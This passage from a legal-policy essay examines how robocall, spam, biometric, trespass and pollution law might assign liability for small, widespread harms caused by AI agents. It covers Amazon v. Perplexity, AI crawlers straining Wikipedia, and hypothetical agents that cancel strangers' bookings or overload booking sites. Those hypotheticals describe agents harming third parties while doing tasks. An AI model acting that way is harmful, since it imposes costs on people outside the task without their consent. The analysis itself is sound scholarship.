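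Phone technology has changed at the same time. Since June 2021, large phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, so the receiving company can check whether the caller's number is genuine. This system, called STIR/SHAKEN, resembles the identifiers that AI agents could present to outside services. A valid signature shows only that the number is not fake, not that the caller is honest. By early 2026, about 45% of call traffic carried a full signature.

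Phone companies use the signatures to help decide which calls to block or label as likely spam. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 providers from a register, and other companies then had to refuse their calls. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers credit the signatures with a fall of about 11% in faked, illegal and high-volume calls from 2021 to 2022, but says the effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to pinpoint. Some callers may have switched to texts, which the signatures do not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

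The effect of private lawsuits is even harder to isolate. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialler" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. This made private suits harder to bring, and fewer people sued for a while. Complaints began to fall that same year, but signatures had also become compulsory and government agencies were pursuing phone companies. Slides prepared for ANA (2024), an advertisers' association, contrast a fall in robocalls between 2023 and 2024 with a 32.8% rise in TCPA suits. The slides present this as a sign of excessive litigation, but the same pattern would also be expected if the suits were deterring calls.

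A better test would count illegal calls by otherwise lawful companies before and after a change in the penalty. There seems to be no such count, and the federal act covers every state, so none can serve as a comparison. The evidence shows that private suits did not end illegal robocalls, but not whether companies like ViSalus would have made many more calls without those suits.

### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

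Setting a fixed price also means deciding what to count. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. It sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The hamburger chain White Castle had its workers scan their fingers to use its computers and see their pay slips. If a worker did this every day for years without having given valid consent, that could be one violation or more than a thousand, depending on whether each scan counts separately.

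In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held, four to three, that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The majority thought the wording of the statute required this result, though it suggested that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when the same company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could claim $9.5 million at $1,000 each.

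Charging a company once per person makes sense for fingerprints, because most of the loss of privacy occurs when the company first stores the print. It would work poorly for junk calls, because a tenth call is at least as annoying as the first, and a company that owed nothing for it would have no financial reason to stop. For AI agents, the law could charge once per person when an agent copies a stranger's contact details, but once per act when it sends messages or cancels bookings.

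A cap on the total would create a worse problem. Waguespack suggests one for the TCPA, modelled on a health privacy law whose lowest tier charges $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year. A company reaches that limit after 250 identical violations and pays nothing for any more that year. The hypothetical developer would pay $25,000 for 12 million incidents, so it would leave out a $3 million safeguard. The cap protects a small business that makes an honest mistake, but it removes a large one's incentive to avoid repeating the mistake millions of times. A lower price per violation, as in *Golan*, would reduce extreme awards and still charge for every extra violation.

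### When an AI makes the call

In February 2024 the FCC declared that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. An agent that uses one to call a stranger's mobile phone therefore needs consent, even if it is not selling anything. If the AI Village agents had phoned people to thank them, Sage might have owed $500 for each call to a mobile. Sage would probably have owed nothing under the act for sending the same message by text, because the agents chose their recipients individually and were not advertising. Email falls under a different law.

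In *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), as Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA in private lawsuits. Courts will probably still accept the FCC's ruling on AI voices, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. They are more likely to reject its less obvious interpretations.

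The FCC had treated text messages as calls since 2003. On 14 July 2026, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that a text is not a "telephone call" in the part of the act that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. American Legal Blogger's *Seventh Circuit Narrows Private TCPA Claims for Marketing Texts* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision: in 1991 a telephone call ordinarily meant communication by sound, and elsewhere in the same section Congress used a broader term that expressly included messages. The rules on automated calls and state laws on marketing texts still apply, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

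Trial courts elsewhere are split. A Georgia court had already dismissed a similar claim in February, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims*. But a Texas court held in January that texts are calls, according to the National Law Review, and an Arizona court held the same in April. For now, a company whose agent repeatedly sends sales texts to people on the registry may owe up to $500 a message in Phoenix but nothing under the same rule in Chicago.

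The Arizona case also shows how much harder it is to win without a fixed price. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) describes a man who complained of 350 marketing texts, many of them before eight in the morning. The judge let him pursue an ordinary tort claim for invasion of privacy alongside his TCPA claims, because so many messages could amount to a "course of hounding." If a company's AI agent sent two texts each to a million people, none of them would have a realistic chance with that tort claim.

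### Who makes a call that software places?

Suing the caller is fairly simple when a company uses AI to find its own customers. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action against a law firm and two affiliates that allegedly used AI-generated calls to look for clients. It is less clear at what point a company that supplies the technology becomes responsible for its customers' calls.

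The leading AI example comes from the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, used an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice to call nearly 10,000 voters and discourage them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of Kathleen Sullivan, a well-known local Democrat. The League of Women Voters and three recipients sued Kramer and two companies that helped deliver the calls, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation.

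The companies replied that they had not "initiated" the calls, which the act requires for liability over calls to home landlines. Under the FCC's test, as described in National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025), a company initiates a call if it takes the steps needed to physically place it or is so involved that it should be considered responsible. The FCC also thinks that a calling platform can't simply blame its customers if it knowingly lets them break the law.

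In March 2025 the court assumed that neither company had physically placed the calls, but it refused to dismiss the case. Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped refine the message and suggested telling voters to call Sullivan's personal number if they wanted no more calls. Life Corporation had allegedly used its network to deliver thousands of the calls. The court decided only that these allegations, if true, could make the companies liable. *McLaughlin* was decided three months later, so other courts are now free to reject the FCC's test and adopt a narrower one.

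This test is hard to apply to AI agents. An ordinary calling platform dials the numbers its customer provides and plays the customer's recording. An agent may find the numbers, write the message and place the calls itself, so the developer's product has a much larger role in the calls. But the developer may know nothing about a particular call, whereas Voice Broadcasting allegedly discussed the script with Kramer. A deployer that sells an AI voice service for telephone marketing is more like the New Hampshire companies. It could check numbers against the registry and require proof of consent before its agent dials. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't make those checks, because it doesn't know which numbers its customers' systems will call.

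William Lowry, a Virginia consumer, sued OpenAI in 2025 over texts from a company called Fresh Start Group, which used phone numbers from the communications firm Twilio. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, he seeks to hold the developer directly liable for what its users send, according to *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts*, a post on TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend companies in such cases. The proposed class is everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if their number was on the Do Not Call Registry and OpenAI did not have their consent. No ruling appears to have been reported, and the case's current status is unclear.

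A court that agreed with *Steidinger* would reject the do-not-call claim because the messages were texts. A court that applied the FCC's test would ask how much OpenAI knew and did, and writing a message is much less involvement than sending it. The class would also include customers of many unrelated businesses, each with its own consent records, and the blog's author expects the class definition to fail. But the author thinks the suit might have merit if Lowry can show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its users were constantly breaking the law.

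In the same post, a defence lawyer speculates that OpenAI's exposure could exceed a trillion dollars. The lawyer admits to having no statistics, guesses that people use OpenAI's technology for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day, and supposes that 1% are illegal. The lawyer puts the result at "tens of millions" of illegal messages a day, but 1% of hundreds of millions is only a few million. Two million messages at $500 each would come to $1 billion a day, or about $1.5 trillion over the four years in which people can sue. That total also assumes that OpenAI is liable for every message and that no judge would reduce the award.

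## Can the operator of an overloaded service sue instead of its users?

Phone companies earn a fraction of a cent from each junk call they pass on, but junk email costs email providers money because they have to store and filter each message and deal with complaints about the ones that get through. If a million customers each lose a few seconds, none of them will sue, but their provider may have spent enough on servers and staff to justify a lawsuit. As a single plaintiff, it doesn't need a class action, and its records may show where the messages came from.

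When AI agents flood a booking site or an online encyclopaedia with requests, each user suffers a short delay, while the operator pays for extra capacity. A lawsuit by the operator could protect the users too, as long as the same conduct causes both harms.

### What spam costs and what it earns

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in losses for every dollar of sales. The revenue figure relies on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. In a 2008 study, researchers took over part of a network of hijacked computers and found that nearly 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to only 28 purchases.

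These figures are old, and they compare American costs with worldwide revenue, so the true ratio was probably higher. The costs would also have been much higher if firms had not already been paying for filters. An earlier version, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), puts the ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

Spam should be easy to deter, because the ratio of its harm to spammers' revenue is 100 to 1. If spammers had expected to pay for just 1% of the harm, the payments would have used up all their revenue. Spam continued, so they probably expected to pay for less than that. The hypothetical agent developer, by comparison, has to expect to pay for about 16% of the harm before its safeguard is worth building.

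### Who may sue over an unwanted email

The main American law on spam, the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, limits unsolicited commercial email but does not ban it. A company may email strangers without their consent if it does not disguise the sender or use a misleading subject line, identifies the message as an advertisement, gives a postal address, and stops within ten business days of a recipient's request.

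The right to opt out is of little use to Robin Sloan, because his unwanted emails come from many unconnected people who have probably each written only once. The act's main rules would not have applied to the AI Village's thank-you notes, because the notes were not commercial.

Recipients cannot sue under the act. The Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general do most of the enforcing, and *15 USC 7706* lets an attorney general seek damages on behalf of a state's residents. The only private party that can sue is a "provider of Internet access service" that a violation has adversely affected. Such a provider can claim up to $100 for each message with false sender information, whatever the message cost it to handle. A provider that spent $1,000 handling a million such emails could therefore claim up to $100 million. For most other violations, damages are up to $25 a message, and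 the basic award cannot exceed $1 million. At $25 a message, a spammer reaches that limit after 40,000 messages, and further messages add nothing to the basic award.

James Gordon tried to use the provider's right to sue. According to Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements*, he ran a website that gave email addresses to himself, friends and family, signed those addresses up to 100 to 150 mailing lists, and then sued many of the companies that wrote to them. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that he was not a genuine provider and that the emails had not harmed him in the way the act requires. A provider must show a real burden on its service, such as extra equipment or staff time, not just the annoyance that any recipient feels. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Deals Blow to "Professional" CAN-SPAM Complaint Mills* (2009) explains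 that the court thought Congress had wanted to keep out opportunists attracted by the fixed damages.

The result seems right for someone who sought out spam. But the court declined to define "Internet access service", and the law professor Eric Goldman, in *An End to Spam Litigation Factories*, complained that he could not tell why the term excluded Gordon but might cover his service providers. The operator of a booking site or discussion forum would find it just as hard to predict whether it could sue.

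Gordon also lost his claims under Washington State's spam law, because CAN-SPAM overrides most state rules on commercial email (Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Limits Standing Under CAN-SPAM Act, Preempts Washington Anti-Spam Statute* (2009) summarises the ruling). But state laws against deception still apply. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), Washington's highest court held that the same state law forbids any false or misleading subject line, such as one announcing the last day of a sale that then continues. Recipients could at that time claim $500 per email, so a few of them had a remedy much like the one for junk calls.

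### Filters, banks and lawsuits

Large providers have won very large judgments under CAN-SPAM but collected little. In 2008 a court ordered Adam Guerbuez, a Canadian, to pay Facebook $873 million over about four million messages, and he later declared bankruptcy. Lawsuits probably do more to restrain companies with a reputation and assets to protect, like Virtumundo, but those companies send little of the worst spam.

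Filtering has done far more for recipients. Spam still made up nearly half of all email in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky, but most people see little of it. CAN-SPAM, as recorded in the U.S. Code, helped slightly by not interfering with providers' policies of refusing mail. Filters do not make spammers compensate anyone for the harm, but they reduce the number of sales per million emails. Reiley and Rao point to a drawback of filtering, arguing that spam helped to concentrate email in a few companies because large providers can filter more cheaply.

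Another approach was to stop the sellers from getting paid. In 2011 a team led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, bought goods advertised in spam and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, software and imitation luxury goods on offer. Brand owners then complained to the card networks, which could make those banks close the sellers' accounts. This hurt some sellers badly, since finding a new bank is much harder than finding a new server. But Rao and Reiley warn against proposals that assume spammers will not adapt. After network companies cut off the hosting firm McColo in November 2008, spam fell by roughly two thirds, but it recovered within months.

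No one has cleanly separated the effects of these measures, but lawsuits seem to come a distant third. The private measures can also use small complaints in a way that courts can't. Clicking "report spam" takes a second, and since 2024 Gmail has told bulk senders to keep such reports below 0.3% of their messages or risk having their mail blocked. That gives them a direct reason to avoid annoying people. But the rule applies only to those who send Gmail users about 5,000 or more messages a day. If 10,000 people each have an agent send 500 emails, the agents send five million messages and no sender reaches the threshold. For the rule to cover those emails, Gmail would have to count messages by agent or developer.

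### Trespassing on a server

American operators had begun to sue before CAN-SPAM existed, using trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers intentional interference with someone else's movable property, such as borrowing a neighbour's cart and returning it with a broken wheel. The defendant need not have intended the damage. The tort is difficult to apply to small harms because the interference must cause some harm.

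In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), an Ohio federal court applied the tort of trespass to chattels to spam. Cyber Promotions had kept sending advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers after CompuServe told it to stop, and had disguised their origin to get past the filters. The messages used storage and processing power, though they did no physical damage. They also annoyed subscribers, many of whom paid by time online and were therefore paying to read and delete them. The court counted the resulting loss of goodwill as an injury to CompuServe, so the subscribers' small losses helped support its claim. The court granted an injunction.

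A federal judge took the idea further in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions, and its software queried eBay's site up to 100,000 times a day, about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. Although there was no sign that these requests had slowed the site, the judge granted an injunction, partly because other companies would probably do the same if Bidder's Edge could continue, and together they might overload eBay.

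Suppose a website has 20% spare capacity and each crawler (a program that automatically visits and copies web pages) adds 1.5% to the load. Thirteen crawlers do no harm, and the fourteenth overloads the site. If only actual harm counts, the website's operator must wait for the fourteenth, whose owner can fairly object that it behaved exactly like the others. The *eBay* reasoning lets the operator act against the first one. An injunction governs future conduct, so it makes some sense to ask what will happen if the court refuses to grant it.

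The objection is that Bidder's Edge lost because of what other companies might do. Almost any visit to a website would be harmful if enough people made it, so this reasoning could justify excluding anyone the operator dislikes. The operator could also wait until the load becomes a problem and then limit every crawler's requests.

California's Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had sent six emails criticising Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not a trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. It did not count the time employees spent reading them as an injury to the computers. But the court did not reject the *eBay* argument outright, noting that Intel had not shown that others were likely to copy Hamidi.

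When an AI developer supplies the same software to every user, the operator can much more easily show that other users are likely to behave the same way. But if the court looks at each user's visits instead of the developer's design, the trivial-contribution rule might excuse every visit.

### How heavy is the load from AI?

The best-documented case is Wikipedia. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) cites figures from 2025 that show a 50% rise since January 2024 in the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Bots accounted for 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. By early 2026, crawlers were sending Wikipedia more requests than people were, according to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Many of these crawlers collect training data and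 are simpler than AI agents, but they put the same kind of load on a website.

Crawlers cost more to serve than readers because they visit pages that hardly anyone else wants. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* explains that Wikimedia keeps popular material in several data centres around the world and fetches the rest from a central one. After former President Jimmy Carter died, many people watched a long video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. Wikimedia is normally well prepared for such a rush, and it blamed the crawlers. This is a good example of accumulated harm because the site would probably have coped with either the viewers or the crawlers alone.

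Smaller sites have reported similar trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, over 90% of the 66 research archives that replied had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week.

The operator of an overloaded service could probably satisfy *Hamidi*, because it can point to outages and bills. But a loss of $5,000 may be a negative-value claim too. The operator also has to find the defendant. Wikimedia Foundation's July 2025 slides, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, list false identities among the changes in crawlers' behaviour. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes an apparent surge of readers from Brazil that turned out to be bots.

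Wikimedia has mostly chosen to negotiate. It describes the problem in its slides as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not," and now sells high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Khattar and Kostakis accept that heavy commercial users should pay but worry that Wikipedia could come to depend on a few AI companies, so they suggest capping the share of its budget that any one client can provide. Such deals cover the cost of the servers but do less about the loss of human readers, who supply Wikipedia's donations and volunteers. Human page views fell by 8% in the spring and summer of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

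### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading dispute over agents themselves is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can search and buy on Amazon through the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

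The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a plaintiff add up small harms to reach its minimum loss, but the defendant must also have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives the minimum as $5,000 of loss in a year, which 2,500 incidents at $2 each would reach.

In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The appeals court suspended the order about a week later (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions.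 Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and the Assistant was merely a tool.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to bar the agent, so the August ruling stands.

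That ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon could therefore still sue for trespass to chattels, though it would have to show that the Assistant impaired its servers. The result could also differ for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers and contacts websites directly. Developers therefore have an incentive to send the same requests through customers' computers, which reduces their legal risk without reducing the load on the website.

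If the user is the one who gains access, the operator may go after users instead. Goldman raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy's post, and the court pointed out that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon has since moved in that direction. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta, with a notice telling shoppers that using an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted. A contract claim does not require proof that the service slowed down. But it falls on the user, who has the least control over the agent's design, unless Amazon can show that the developer accepted the terms too.

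### When the operator wants something different

Amazon's interests differ from its customers'. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists degraded shopping and privacy risks among Amazon's complaints, along with the work of filtering out agents' visits before it charges advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The argument is self-serving but has merit, because an agent that ignores sponsored products costs Amazon money and may save the shopper some. If courts counted lost advertising revenue as damage, the operator could recover the most from the agents that served its customers best.

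Amazon's security concerns are more legitimate. It says Muse appears to capture customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. A court could examine that dispute directly, without giving Amazon a general right to exclude agents.

A broad right to exclude would also affect people who are not shopping. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned in the Perplexity case that liability for automated tools would discourage journalism and research. To check whether a shop charges different customers different prices, a reporter needs to make many visits that the shop would rather prevent.

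Operators can also have too little reason to sue. The gym lost nothing when Andrew's agent removed a stranger from its waiting list, because the class was full either way. The coach line gained a $2 rebooking fee. Unwanted email does cost the provider money, but very little. A million emails that take ten seconds each waste about $56,000 of the recipients' time at $20 an hour. If handling each message costs the provider a thousandth of a cent, it loses $10. After *Hamidi*, a California court would count the provider's loss but probably not the recipients' wasted time.

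A developer liable only to operators would build agents that put little load on servers. It would limit how often they send requests, stop them from downloading the same page twice and have them spread bookings over several minutes. It would have much less reason to stop them from cancelling a stranger's seat, because that takes only one request.

The developer might not label its agents either, since Perplexity refused to. Developers might accept a duty to identify their agents if operators had to admit any labelled agent that kept to a reasonable request limit and posed no particular security risk. Someone would have to decide what limit is reasonable, and operators would be tempted to set it low.

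The law could also give operators a larger stake in their users' losses. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks bear most of the cost of card fraud and have good reason to fight it. If a coach line had to refund every passenger who lost a seat because of a flaw in its website, 100,000 cancellations at $2 each would cost it $200,000. That would be worth suing over. An unauthorised change to the coach line's own booking records is also closer to a trespass than anything the passengers could allege. The coach line might instead find it cheaper to repair the website, which would protect the passengers just as well. Or it might block every agent, including those of customers who only wanted to buy a ticket.

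## What does pollution law do when no single contribution matters?

An operator can sue only over damage to its own service. Robin Sloan was bothered most by the loss of trust in email from strangers, but nobody owns that trust. Nobody owns the air or a public river either, so pollution law has long had to deal with damage that each contributor adds very little to.

In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), the owner of a flour mill in Maryland sued a butcher who let blood from a slaughterhouse run into the mill's stream. Many other people polluted the same stream. The state's highest court accepted that the butcher's share might have been harmless on its own, but held that this was no defence because the contributions together fouled the water. The mill's owner could get a court order against the butcher and against each of the other polluters. But stopping one polluter would hardly have made the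 water cleaner, and stopping the others would have taken many more lawsuits.

### Stopping a cement plant or making it pay

Orders to stop polluting could be drastic. In 1913 New York's highest court upheld one against a pulp mill that had cost over $1 million, although the farmer downstream was losing only about $100 a year.

The same court changed its approach in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970). The company had invested more than $45 million in a plant near Albany that employed over 300 people. Neighbours sued over the dust and vibration, and the trial court found that their property had permanently lost $185,000 in value. The higher court ruled that the plant would have to stop unless the company paid permanent damages, a single payment for all past and future harm.

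The majority thought that no single cement company could quickly invent a way to eliminate the dust, and that the prospect of paying damages would encourage the whole industry to look for one. Judge Jasen, in dissent, objected that the company was buying a licence to continue a wrong and, once it had paid, would have no further reason to reduce the dust for these neighbours' sake. He would have given it 18 months to solve the problem.

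The case for ordering payment instead of an injunction is weaker when the developer can comply by changing its software. A court can order a developer to stop its agents from cancelling other people's bookings without closing a $45 million plant. If the court prefers payment, it should at least make the developer pay every year. A single sum for all future cancellations would remove the developer's reason to add a safeguard later, when it might be cheaper.

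The damages in *Boomer* covered only the neighbours who sued, and the majority said that cleaning up the air was a job for government rather than for a lawsuit between private parties. At the end of 1970, Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which required national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air, whatever their source. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, if a river is still too dirty after factories have met their individual limits, the state must work out how much of a pollutant the river can take in a day and divide that total among the sources.

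This approach works much better for factories than for farms. A factory that discharges through a pipe needs a federal permit, which can include its share of the total. Farms generally don't need a permit for the fertiliser that rain washes off their fields, so reductions depend on state programmes that are often voluntary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regards such diffuse runoff as the leading remaining cause of water quality problems. Setting a total is therefore not enough unless someone can make the small contributors keep to it.

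### A right that belongs to everyone

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. It began as a crime in medieval England, where a typical example was blocking the king's highway. The shared right distinguishes a public nuisance from a large number of private complaints. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* (1979) gives the example of a polluted stream. Pollution that kills the fish in a navigable river is a public nuisance because everyone had a right to fish there, but pollution that merely stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land isn't one for that reason alone.

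Usually a public authority sues. A private person can sue only after suffering a different kind of harm from everyone else. If a builder leaves a trench across a road, the drivers who have to go round it can't sue for the delay, but a cyclist who falls in and breaks a leg can. This rule avoids thousands of suits over a few minutes each, but it leaves the authority to decide whether to sue over the delay at all.

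The authority can ask for an injunction or for abatement, which means removing the nuisance or paying to have it removed. Abatement money isn't compensation, so the authority doesn't have to identify the victims or value their losses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, though they knew it was dangerous. The trial judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. An appeals court limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

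Rhode Island had lost a very similar case in 2008. Its Supreme Court held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right, and that many individual rights do not add up to a public one. California's Civil Code defines public nuisance more broadly, covering anything that affects "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. In the invented example, 12 million people a year lose a coach seat as the stranger did, and they resemble the hundred landowners. A public nuisance claim over their seats would very probably fail in Rhode Island but would be at least arguable in California.

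### Sharing the bill for a waste dump

Toxic waste dumps usually have many contributors. Since 1980, the American Superfund law has made four groups pay for cleaning them up: the current owners, those who owned or ran the site during the dumping, those who arranged to have their waste taken there, and transporters who chose the site. They are liable even if they took care and broke no law at the time. If nobody can reasonably divide the harm, liability is joint, so the government can collect the whole bill from one company and leave it to seek money from the others.

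Courts can divide the harm if they have a rough basis for doing so. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railways had owned 19% of a contaminated site for 45% of the time that a chemical distributor used it, and the types of chemicals spilled on their part accounted for two thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the result by half to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the resulting share of 9%. Unlike market-share liability for drugs, this calculation used facts about the site itself.

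Suing everyone who sent a drum of waste is expensive. The research organisation RAND estimated in 1992 that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went on legal and other transaction costs. The law therefore directs the EPA to settle early with small contributors. Suppose a clean-up will cost $30 million and a print shop supplied 0.2% of the waste. Its share is $60,000, and the EPA might add a 50% premium in case the work costs more than expected. The shop pays $90,000, and the other companies can no longer sue it for a contribution.

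Since 2002 the very smallest contributors have generally owed nothing. For waste sent before April 2001, the exemption covers less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids. It doesn't apply if the waste added significantly to the cost of the clean-up, as even a small amount of something very poisonous can.

A similar scheme could work in the case where 1,000 agents overloaded the clinic's booking website. The users would owe nothing. Developer D, whose agents sent 15% of the requests, could settle early for its $750 share plus a premium. Developer A, whose agents sent 40%, would be liable for the rest but could try to recover some of it from B and C. The clinic would then not have to sue four companies over $5,000. But joint liability would be unfair to a careful developer that had to cover the shares of careless ones that had gone out of business, so it seems best to reserve it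 for cases where the records aren't good enough to divide the harm among the developers.

### A price for every ton

Superfund deals with damage that has already happened, while a charge on emissions makes polluters pay as they pollute. If the charge per ton equals the harm a ton does, a company will cut every ton that costs less to avoid than to emit. Nobody needs to prove that the company was careless or that its emissions made anyone ill.

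Charges can work even when each contribution is trivial. From March 2002, Irish shops had to charge 15 cents for each plastic bag, largely to reduce litter. *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?* (Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira, 2007) reports that use fell from an estimated 328 bags per person a year to 21. Running the levy took only about 3% of the revenue, because shops collected it at the till and the tax office dealt with the shops. Fining people for dropping bags would have cost far more per bag.

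A system of tradable permits sets the total amount of pollution instead of its price. Suppose one power plant can avoid a ton of sulphur dioxide for $200 and another for $800. If the first avoids an extra ton and sells its permit to the second for $500, each is $300 better off and the total is unchanged. The United States introduced such a system for power plants in 1995 to reduce acid rain. Plants had to monitor their chimneys continuously and faced an automatic fine of $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each ton emitted without a permit. Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. The permits did not cause all of this fall, since cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal more attractive.

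Permits suit sulphur dioxide because a ton is easy to measure and does about the same damage whichever company emits it, though location matters somewhat. Requests to a website are also fairly easy to count and fairly similar in the harm they do. Emails vary more, because a careful question to an author does much less harm than the 400th automated promotional email.

### "It's only one percent"

Small contributors often ask for an exemption because regulating them would make little difference to the total. Kevin Stack and Michael Vandenbergh answer this argument in *The One Percent Problem* (2011), which is mainly about climate change. When a problem consists largely of small contributions, regulators who accept the argument from one contributor will have to accept it from many others, and the problem can't be solved. The size of a contribution also doesn't determine how much it would cost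 to reduce, and cutting one percent of a very large harm may be well worthwhile if it is cheap.

The size of a share also depends on how the agents are grouped. At the clinic, each user's agent sent 0.1% of the requests, but Developer A's agents together sent 40%.

There is a reasonable case for some exemptions, because supervising each contributor takes resources. Inspecting 1,000 patients who each made one booking would be absurd. But it is more sensible to regulate whoever controls many contributions at once, as the Irish did with shops, than to ignore the contributions.

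In *Lliuya v. RWE*, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide sued a German energy company in a German court over its greenhouse gas emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued RWE for about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, to match the company's estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the start of the industrial era. The trial court dismissed the claim because so many emitters had contributed that it could not trace the danger to RWE.

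The Higher Regional Court in Hamm also rejected his claim on appeal in May 2025, but only because the evidence put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, too low for a court to order protection. It held that, in principle, a large emitter can be required to pay its proportion of the cost of preventing such damage, even on another continent. The court dismissed the worry that everybody could then sue everybody, because ordinary people's emissions are far too small, while RWE is one of the world's major emitters.

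The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Lliuya got no money. But it should reassure a user who fears being sued over a single request to an agent, though it is much less reassuring for the developer. Few property owners would spend ten years in court for €17,000, a tiny sum by the standards of international litigation. Lliuya was plainly suing for the principle, with support from the environmental organisation Germanwatch.

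### Boulder against the oil companies

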